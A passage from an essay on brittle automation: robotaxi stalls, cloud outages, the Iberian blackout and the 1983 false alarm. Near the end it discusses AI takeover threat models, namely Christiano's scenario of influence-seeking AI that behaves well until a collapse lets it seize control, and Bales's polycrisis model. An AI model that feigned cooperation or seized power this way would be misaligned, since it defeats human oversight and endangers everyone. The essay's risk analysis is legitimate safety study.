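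GPT-4, LLaMA-8B and GPT-4o each played 15 rounds. GPT-4 often calculated the best order correctly and then adjusted it for risk, even when no loss was possible. In the most volatile conditions, the models kept changing their orders in response to the latest demand, whereas people did so less than 40% of the time. Giving the models the formula significantly improved their decisions. All three models are now old, but Chen says newer ones still have biases, partly for different reasons.

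Combining a model with a formula may therefore make more sense than choosing between them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) works with a standard rule called capped base-stock, under which a business orders enough to reach a target stock level but never more than a set maximum. The paper uses a language model's general knowledge in place of the many additional data series that other learning systems need. A program with that knowledge could anticipate a festival that might not be predictable from past sales alone.

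Another possibility is to have the model write the rule. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) analyses an ordering rule that a language model designed. The rule estimates how much stock will remain when the next delivery arrives, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and orders

*T* − *m* − γ*s*

units, where *T* is the target stock and γ sets how the rule responds to uncertainty. An order can't be negative or exceed a physical limit. With γ = 0, this is an existing method called projected inventory-level control. If *T* is 200, *m* is 120 and *s* is 20, that method orders 80 units, while the new rule with γ = −0.5 orders 90, because it buys more when future stock is less certain.

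A rule of this kind always gives the same order for the same inputs, so it avoids the variation that Long and colleagues found between identical games. It is also as fixed as any rule a human programmer might write. If a port closes and deliveries start taking five weeks, the rule will keep calculating future stock from the old delivery times until someone updates them.

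## When many machines need help at once

When an ordering rule no longer suits current conditions, or a driverless car cannot determine whether to cross a junction, a person has to step in. That person is a fallback, meaning whatever takes over when an automated system cannot proceed. Firms usually size their fallback for ordinary days, when machines need help one at a time. If a shared cause stops many machines at once, the same staff can have hours of backlog within the first hour.

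### A help desk in a blackout

Suppose a robotaxi company's staff can answer 120 requests for help an hour, and its cars normally send 60. If the requests are independent, most hours will bring between 45 and 75, and practically none will bring more than 120. The average request will wait half a minute or less. A manager who studied a year of these records would probably conclude that the team was too big.

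Then a blackout shuts off the traffic lights, and the cars send 600 requests an hour. Staff still answer 120, so the backlog grows by 480 an hour. After one hour, a new request has 480 others ahead of it and waits 480/120 = 4 hours. In general, if requests arrive at rate λ and staff answer them at a lower rate μ, a request that arrives after *t* hours waits (λ − μ)*t*/μ hours.

If the power returns after that first hour and requests drop back to 60 an hour, staff can clear only 60 backlogged requests an hour, so they need another eight hours to finish. Doubling the team would cut the wait at the end of that first hour from four hours to an hour and a half. To keep up with requests during the blackout, the company would need five times its normal team, which would be idle for 90% of an ordinary day.

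This calculation assumes that every answer is useful. Suppose instead that a request expires after 30 minutes because the traffic around the car has changed, and the car then sends a new one. If staff take requests in order without checking their age, then within 40 minutes every request they answer has expired, and they free no cars despite working as hard as before.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

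On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

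Sometimes, however, the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it. The car stays still until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and says it worked well in smaller outages. This time requests spiked, replies slowed, and some of the waiting cars blocked streets.

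Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its service, that it had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. It said the requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately after the city went dark, according to The Voice SF, a local news site.

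The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakes stops for cars when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Its figure of 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with Waymo's figure of over 96%.

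According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Other queues at Waymo filled up. Carroll's staff called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. City staff could have told Waymo which cars were in an ambulance's way, but they were waiting in the queue. Fortune (2025) described a passenger in a stationary car who gave up on customer support because so many others were calling. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly and got through quickly.

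Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put Waymo's fleet in all cities at more than 2,500 cars. Even with all 70 on duty, each assistant would have had to cover about 36 cars. That is enough assistants if cars rarely need help. Waymo declined to tell the city its actual ratio of assistants to cars.

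A competent human driver would have crossed the dark junctions without phoning anyone. But human drivers also struggled that evening. They were part of the gridlock, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo's software mostly did what a good driver does at each junction. Its weakness was that hundreds of cars sent separate requests about the same blackout, and answering one did not help the next. Someone who knew that a district had no power should have had to enter this only once.

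Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and an alert goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo's own figures support this description.

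### Cars that block one another

The help desk example leaves out that stuck cars can block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. To clear such a jam, the company has to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its software and assistants treat every car as independent.

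Suppose three cars are lined up in a narrow street and the rear one requested help first. If assistants answer in order of arrival, the rear car gets permission to cross a junction it cannot reach. By the time the two in front have moved, that permission may be out of date, and the car would then have to request help again. If a third of answers go to cars that cannot use them, a team that gives 120 answers an hour frees only 80 cars an hour. Each car it fails to free may trap another, which further reduces the share of answers that are useful.

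Smith suspected that something like this had happened. He had seen weak systems for sorting and reassigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thought they could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He offered this as speculation, and said the blackout might instead have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice. In its account, Waymo confirmed the overload but did not describe how it ordered the queue. It told the March hearing that it was creating a kind of triage, which suggests the old arrangement had been inadequate.

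### Fireworks and floods

Waymo's repairs after the blackout dealt mainly with dead traffic signals, but the next mass stall had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, crowds left a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, while the bridge was closed. ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed.

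People in ordinary cars also said they were stuck for hours, so congestion explains part of this. But many people also lost phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once even when the connection works. It is unclear whether the cars lost contact too, but if they did, the crowd both caused them to need help and kept the assistants from reaching them.

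On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across the city. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. Another passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. He could not reach support and guessed that too many others were calling.

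Waymo reacted sooner to the storm than it had to the December blackout, when it kept operating for almost five hours after the main outage began. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm for hours and reduced its service before pausing it entirely. Passengers saw notice of the pause shortly after 11 a.m., less than an hour after the stall on Oak Street.

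So the managers' part of the repair seems to have carried over, at least partly, to a new kind of emergency, but the software's part did not, because knowing which districts have no power does not help a car estimate the depth of a puddle. The day before the storm, California had barred Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including some in which cars entered construction zones, so unfamiliar road conditions were causing trouble even when there weren't many cars needing help at once.

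According to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026), the company paused all service in San Francisco five days later, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, to avoid further storms, with no date set for its return. Pausing service is prudent as long as the city has other taxis and forecasts are reliable. But earthquakes come without a forecast, and Koopman argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle one.

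### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest mass stall outside the United States happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Shortly before 9 p.m., police began to get reports that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, had stopped in the middle of roads. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some did not want to step out into fast traffic, and local media reported that a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured.

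Some passengers reached an agent much faster than others. One pressed the emergency button and got through in about 15 seconds, and the agent told him that there was a network fault and he could get out. Another pressed his several times, but the system disconnected him. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

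Police blamed a "system failure", a term that covers many possible causes. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. It adds that several cars behind ran into them. This explanation is plausible and fits what the agent told the passenger, but it is not an official finding. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

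If the commentary is right, the stall began with an ordinary fault in the cloud platform. Wuhan's streets had not changed, and more adaptable cars would not have kept the platform running. But the cars then followed a fixed response, stopping in their lanes regardless of where they were or how many others were doing the same. A taxi driver whose radio goes dead on an elevated road keeps driving, or at least looks for somewhere to pull over. The draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, finished that June, requires driving software to cope by itself when communications or remote help fail.

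In late April, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reported that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. The restrictions also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorizing robotaxis again by late July. In August, Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts.

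### CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services

Two failures of ordinary business software are much better documented than the Wuhan stall, because the companies published detailed post-mortems. They also show that recovery can take far longer than finding the fault.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and gets frequent updates about new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 one such update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). They had all received the same small configuration file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. The definition for one type of rule listed 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20.

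The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, because the program never had to read it. Every rule in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases accepted any value, as did the first rules it sent to customers. The July update contained a rule that needed the actual value, so the program tried to read an item that did not exist, and the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the file to a small group of machines first, so customers' computers around the world crashed at the same time.

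A central correction could not easily reach the machines. CrowdStrike's software loads while Windows is starting, so many computers crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Suppose a firm has 10,000 such computers and 20 technicians, and each repair takes one technician 15 minutes. Together they repair 80 computers an hour and need 125 hours to finish, even if they have time to spare on a normal day. Many machines were back within hours, but CrowdStrike did not report about 99% of them online until 29 July, ten days after the crash.

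Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other firms. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a single wrong record made its database service, DynamoDB, unreachable in Northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a name into the addresses of machines. To update its entries in this directory automatically, AWS uses one program that regularly draws up a new list of addresses and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, that install it.

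That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The other copy had by then begun its routine clean-up, and it deleted the old list as many versions out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and the directory in a state where none of the three copies could install another list. The copies were meant to back one another up, but they all edited the same records, so one fault could stop all three.

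Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure. Most of the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

The delay came from the backlog that the outage left behind. AWS tracks its physical servers with a program that must check in with each one every few minutes. The check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage, and AWS could not start new virtual machines on a server until the program had registered it again. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to register a huge number of servers at once, which took so long that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The same thing happened at the invented help desk when its staff were answering only expired requests.

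AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the management program, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server was registered. But new virtual machines then needed network settings, and a backlog of these lasted until 10:36. Another automatic system tested machines whose settings had not arrived yet, marked them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off these automatic removals at 9:36. For almost the first three hours, customers could not open support cases because of another fault in the system that checks their accounts.

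Both failures began with ordinary software faults, a missing check at CrowdStrike and an unlucky sequence of updates at AWS, rather than a change in the outside world. CrowdStrike says the file that crashed was separate from its AI models. Adaptability mattered in the recovery, because AWS's automation could not repair a state that its designers had not foreseen, and its engineers had to work out a remedy overnight without instructions. AWS had enough engineers to do this because the damage was in a few central systems. CrowdStrike's customers knew what to do but did not have enough people to do it on every machine.

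### When a safe stop does harm

Stopping is a sensible default for one machine in doubt, but as Koopman put it, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." The same problem arose in the flash crash of 2010, when trading firms' programs paused together, and at AWS, when it withdrew many working machines at once. The harm from one machine's pause depends on how many others have paused, which the machine usually cannot detect.

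Suppose that crossing a dark junction without confirmation carries a one in 100,000 risk of a crash that would do $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $10. Suppose also that a car standing in the lane costs other people $1 a minute. If an assistant replies in 30 seconds, the check costs 50 cents and is well worth making. After one hour of the invented blackout, the queue is so long that a reply takes four hours, and the check costs $240. The expected loss from crossing is still $10, but a rule that ignores the length of the queue will keep the car waiting.

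Machines in doubt should not always carry on, because they can also all make the same mistake at once. In San Francisco, police directed traffic by hand at some of the junctions where the signals were dark. A fleet programmed to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop could have driven against the officers' directions at all of those junctions.

The harm a stopped machine does depends largely on where it stops. A thousand cars parked at the kerb leave many passengers without a ride, but three stopped in the wrong place held up an ambulance and two fire crews. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe stop needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably does not deserve the level of automation its maker claims for it.

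At the March hearing, Waymo said its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. If that is right, the benefit may well outweigh the harm from an occasional mass stall, since people crash every day and large blackouts are rare. But crash statistics do not include harm from delayed ambulances. A test of one car would not reveal the danger either, because a car gets help quickly when no others are asking for it.

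## What turns a disruption into a catastrophe

The known failures of brittle automation mostly ended within hours or days, and although people lost money and missed holidays, no city ran out of food. Share prices recovered from the flash crash within half an hour, Amazon's cloud was largely working again by the next afternoon, and almost all the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed were back within ten days.

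This record is only partly reassuring. If a catastrophic failure of automation had a constant 7% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going forty years without one, so the record cannot rule out a risk that high. People also depended on automation less for most of those years than they do now. The record is more useful as evidence about recovery, because it shows how long repairs take and what they require.

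### Recovery time and buffers

A disruption becomes a disaster if recovery takes longer than the buffers last, or if the harm cannot be undone. Imagine 60 towns that each get their food from their own automated warehouse and have enough in shops and kitchens for five days. A software fault stops a warehouse completely, a specialist team needs a day to repair it, and the country has four such teams. If 12 warehouses fail together, the teams finish in three days and nobody goes hungry. If 20 fail, the last repairs finish at the end of the fifth day, just as the food runs out. If all 60 fail, the last four towns wait 15 days and spend the last ten without food.

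When failures happen simultaneously, the harm grows much faster than the number of failures. Twenty simultaneous failures leave no town without food, but 30 cause 18 town-days without food (a town-day is one town without food for one day), and 60 cause 220. Sixty failures spread evenly over a year would leave no town without food.

Partial service helps more than one might expect. If a town eats at a share *u* of its normal rate and still gets a share *c* of its normal deliveries, a stock of *B* days lasts

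*B*/(*u* − *c*) days

If staff can load half the usual lorries by hand, five days' food lasts 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 days. If people also eat a fifth less, it lasts almost 17 days, which is longer than the slowest repair. These figures assume that people share the food, but in a panic some families may have enough for a month while their neighbours have none.

A firm lowers *c* when it lets its warehouse staff go and lowers *B* when it cuts its stocks. Neither change has a visible effect until a repair takes too long. Buffers also differ from person to person, so a ten-hour power cut that only inconveniences most people can kill someone whose ventilator has a three-hour battery.

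### Accidents nobody foresaw

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by their complexity and coupling to explain why some failures surprise even experts. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few alternatives. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small faults in such a system will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

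His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed it was shut because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the controls had signaled the valve to close. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

Engineers cannot test for every such combination. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. The combination of waypoints that stopped Britain's air traffic system in 2023 had not occurred in 15 million earlier flight plans.

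Perrow also thought that no organization could manage these systems well. Their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but their tight coupling requires everyone to follow a rehearsed procedure immediately. Adding safety devices makes the systems even more complex. He concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk.

The main criticism of Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied "high-reliability organizations", which run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, the researchers found a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when something went wrong, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. People checked one another's work, trained constantly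 and treated small errors as warnings. If an organization can switch between following orders and improvising, Perrow's dilemma is less strict than he thought.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more near-accidents than the good safety record suggested, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and a low accident rate can be due to luck.

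The Berkeley research is encouraging about brittle automation only where the conditions it studied are present. An aircraft carrier is reliable because it has a large crew that practises every day. A company that automates to employ fewer people gives up much of that protection, and its remaining staff rarely practise doing the work by hand.

### Systems tuned for expected shocks

Skilled design can itself make a system fragile. Carlson and Doyle demonstrated this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a simple model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The yield is the share of the grid still covered by trees after the fire. In a randomly planted forest, the yield falls once the trees are dense enough to form one huge connected patch. A designer who knows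 where sparks usually land can put firebreaks there and plant far more densely, which gave yields above 0.9 in the model.

Tuning firebreaks to the expected pattern of sparks leaves large unbroken patches where sparks are rare. Suppose a forester can divide a forest into only 20 patches, and 90% of fires start in the northern half. The best plan is 15 equal patches in the north and five in the south. The average fire then burns 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 10% = 4% of the forest, compared with 5% if each half had ten patches. If the climate changes and 90% of fires start in the south, the average fire burns 9.3% of the tuned forest but still only 5% of the evenly divided one.

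Carlson and Doyle stressed that their model did not realistically represent any particular system, but they saw the same pattern in computer networks and power grids, which withstand most disturbances yet sometimes collapse after a small one. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they argued that highly structured design and "robust yet fragile" behaviour inevitably go together.

How much fragility is inevitable depends on what the designer tries to achieve. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, pointed out that maximizing the average yield leads to disastrous fires even if sparks land exactly where the designer expected. In their solution of the model, fires more than ten times a given size are only about 32 times rarer. They then considered a cautious designer who gives extra weight to large losses, valuing a fire that burns a share *s* of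 the forest at

(1 − *s*)<sup>α</sup>/α

With α = 1, the designer cares only about the average yield, and lower values of α mean more caution. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield was 0.904 for α = 1, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5. The cautious designs made the largest fires far less likely and reduced the average yield by less than 2%.

Newman and his colleagues also expected these designs to cope better with changes in where sparks land, because their largest patches are smaller, but they did not prove it. They warned that caution could reduce efficiency more in other models, and the sizes of real forest fires are distributed differently from those in the model. A grocer therefore cannot use these figures to decide how much spare stock to keep, but they do show that the last percent or two of efficiency can account for much of the danger.

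### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal had automatic defences against a shortage of generation, but on 28 April 2025 the grids collapsed because the voltage was too high. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), calls it the first blackout of its kind and Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

Besides ordinary power, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a farm halved its output, it also halved its absorption, and the voltage rose. If the voltage rose too far, protective equipment disconnected the farm, which ended its absorption and raised the voltage for its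 neighbours. Like the two booksellers' pricing rules, these reactions formed a feedback loop.

The grid was allowed to run very close to the voltage at which generators could disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report, Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some had protection set to disconnect them sooner than the rules allowed.

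In the half hour before the collapse, operators had damped two episodes of oscillation in the grid, and their measures also raised the voltage. It began climbing again at 12:32. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, gives the main losses:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
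| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts begin disconnecting across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected |

Automatic systems in both countries cut off customers to balance supply and demand, as their designers intended. Like the tuned forest, these defences were vulnerable to a problem they were not designed for. They would have helped in a simple shortage of power, but they could not stop generators from disconnecting because of high voltage. Cutting off customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

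The panel found no single cause. Conventional power stations had also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and rooftop solar panels that grid operators could not monitor switched themselves off as the voltage rose. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machinery.

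No person could have stopped the cascade in the 24 seconds after the first large loss. Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time. The panel recommended automating this step and making wind and solar farms respond to voltage. Both changes would add automation without requiring an AI system that can reason about new situations.

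Recovery took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, or about 17 by UKERC's count. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that can start without it and build outwards from them. Power Magazine reports that this failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and that operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice links at local grid companies and generators also failed. Spain drew on power from France and Morocco too, whose grids were still running. If those countries had also lost power, Spain would have had less outside help to begin the same repairs.

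*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites eight reported deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Half resulted from fires or fumes of the kind caused by candles and improvised generators. The Portuguese victim was a woman who relied on a ventilator.

The indirect toll may have been much higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou compared deaths with the number expected without a blackout. In Spain they estimated 167 extra deaths over three days (95% range 28 to 300), mainly among women aged 85 and over. Over the full week, the excess was no longer distinguishable from zero, possibly because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

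*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a range that included zero. This was the twelfth-largest three-day excess among the 162 days compared, so it could have been chance. The paper also mentions a media count of ten direct deaths.

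More than 50 million people lost power, and for nearly all of them the buffers lasted until it was restored. The mild weather helped. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the August 2003 blackout in New York to a 25% rise in deaths from causes other than accidents.

### The false alarm of 1983

Buffers and repair crews are no help if the harm is permanent, as it would be in a nuclear war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. An American missile could arrive in about half an hour, and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that time to decide on a response. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

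Stanislav Petrov later explained that he doubted the alarm because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system had mistaken for rocket exhaust. This was a distribution shift, because the system's designers had not allowed for such an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite orbit.

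Petrov did better than the software because he had an idea of what a real attack would look like. Someone who had only the satellite signals might have believed them, as the software did. A programmer could have added a rule to ignore attacks by five missiles, but only after thinking of this case, and the rule would have been dangerous if an enemy had learned of it.

How close the world came to war is uncertain. If Petrov had reported an attack, the general staff and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and they could have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. But they would have been under great pressure. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and some Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. A more obedient officer might have passed the warning on, and a system that passed warnings on automatically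 would have.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how an automation failure could become permanent on a much larger scale. He imagined a society that had handed so much of its economy, government and armed forces to AI systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. He called this a "correlated automation failure" and said it would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Their failures would make conditions stranger for the other systems, and more would fail in turn, while frightened people added to the disorder.

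Christiano's scenario resembles the failures of brittle automation on a larger scale, except that its systems are highly competent. He supposed that training would produce some systems that sought influence and behaved well because good behaviour brought them more of it. Once society could no longer recover from a collapse, these systems might gain more by taking control during one than by continuing to cooperate. People could not switch them off and rebuild, as they can after an ordinary accident, because the systems would be too sophisticated to remove. His argument is therefore mainly about agentic risk, with brittleness making the collapse larger.

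One objection is that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to prevent one. Similarly, the world's leaders could all stage coups at the same time, but they don't. But many Chinese military commanders did become warlords in the early twentieth century without any general agreement to do so. The scenario also leaves open which systems would have to fail before recovery became impossible, and losing control of armies would be very different from losing control of warehouses.

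If the machines don't seek influence, the remaining problem is that society depends on them and can't quickly repair or replace them. Recovery is much more likely in this case, because a broken pump controller doesn't resist the engineer who comes to switch it off. But if the last person who could run the pumps by hand retired ten years ago, the water tower may still run dry before anyone learns how.

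### Several harms at once

Failures that would not be catastrophic alone can cause a catastrophe together if one makes the next harder to handle. In the towns example, a fault that stops 15 warehouses does no harm, because four teams can repair them in four days and the towns have enough food for five. Two such faults a month apart also do no harm. If both happen at the same time, the same teams have 30 warehouses to repair, and the towns go without food for a total of 18 town-days.

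Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument about society as a whole. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and accidents, and that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone. The combined damage could then cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is far worse than a blackout or even a famine.

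For the second step, Bales relies mainly on harms that weaken a society's ability to respond to other harms. Emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID did in British hospitals. Inequality can cause unrest and shield the rich from problems they have the power to solve. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. These effects are plausible, and any of them could lengthen recovery. But harms can also offset one another. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage, and that AI might strengthen public services. He sets these possibilities aside to examine how things could go badly wrong.

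The step from disruption to catastrophe is the least secure part of the argument. Bales describes three ways it could happen: a few people or countries gain extreme and lasting power, humans gradually lose control of a society run by AI, or AI systems seize power from a society too weakened to stop them. He calls all three speculative, gives no probabilities, and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve study. He also assumes without argument that AI will keep improving and spread widely while power, at least at first, stays divided among many people and institutions.

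None of the three is a mass breakdown of brittle machines. Bales treats accidents as one harm among several, and thinks they matter mostly because they add strain. His argument therefore does not establish that brittle automation could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. It better supports the narrower worry that a software failure a country would otherwise fix within a week could ruin it if its repair crews and reserves were already committed to another emergency.

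## Whether more adaptable AI would be safer

If less adaptable AI lowers agentic risk but raises systemic risk, the choice between brittle and adaptable AI depends on how much each risk changes and how bad each outcome would be. A small change in the risk of AI systems seizing control from people can outweigh a large change in the risk of a collapse from which people eventually recover.

### Comparing the expected losses

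Suppose a takeover would be 100 times as bad as a systemic collapse. If the takeover killed everyone, about 8 billion people, a collapse on this scale would kill 80 million, far more than any failure of automation has killed so far. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability of a takeover over some period and *p*<sub>S</sub> the probability of a collapse. The expected loss, counted in collapses, is

100*p*<sub>T</sub> + *p*<sub>S</sub>

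Lowering the probability of a takeover by one percentage point reduces this sum by 100 × 0.01 = 1, as much as preventing a collapse that was certain to happen. On these assumptions, keeping AI incapable would be worthwhile even if it made a collapse 99 percentage points more likely.

The conclusion is weaker if incapacity lowers the takeover risk only slightly. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point justifies at most a ten-point rise in the risk of collapse, and a cut of a hundredth justifies only one point. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives guesses, which Redwood calls very uncertain, about the risk if developers take no special precautions. It rates AI that triples the speed of AI research as about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to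 25% for AI that can only just do the research without people. Eliminating a 0.25% risk would justify up to 25 extra points of collapse risk, while eliminating a 5% risk would justify any increase.

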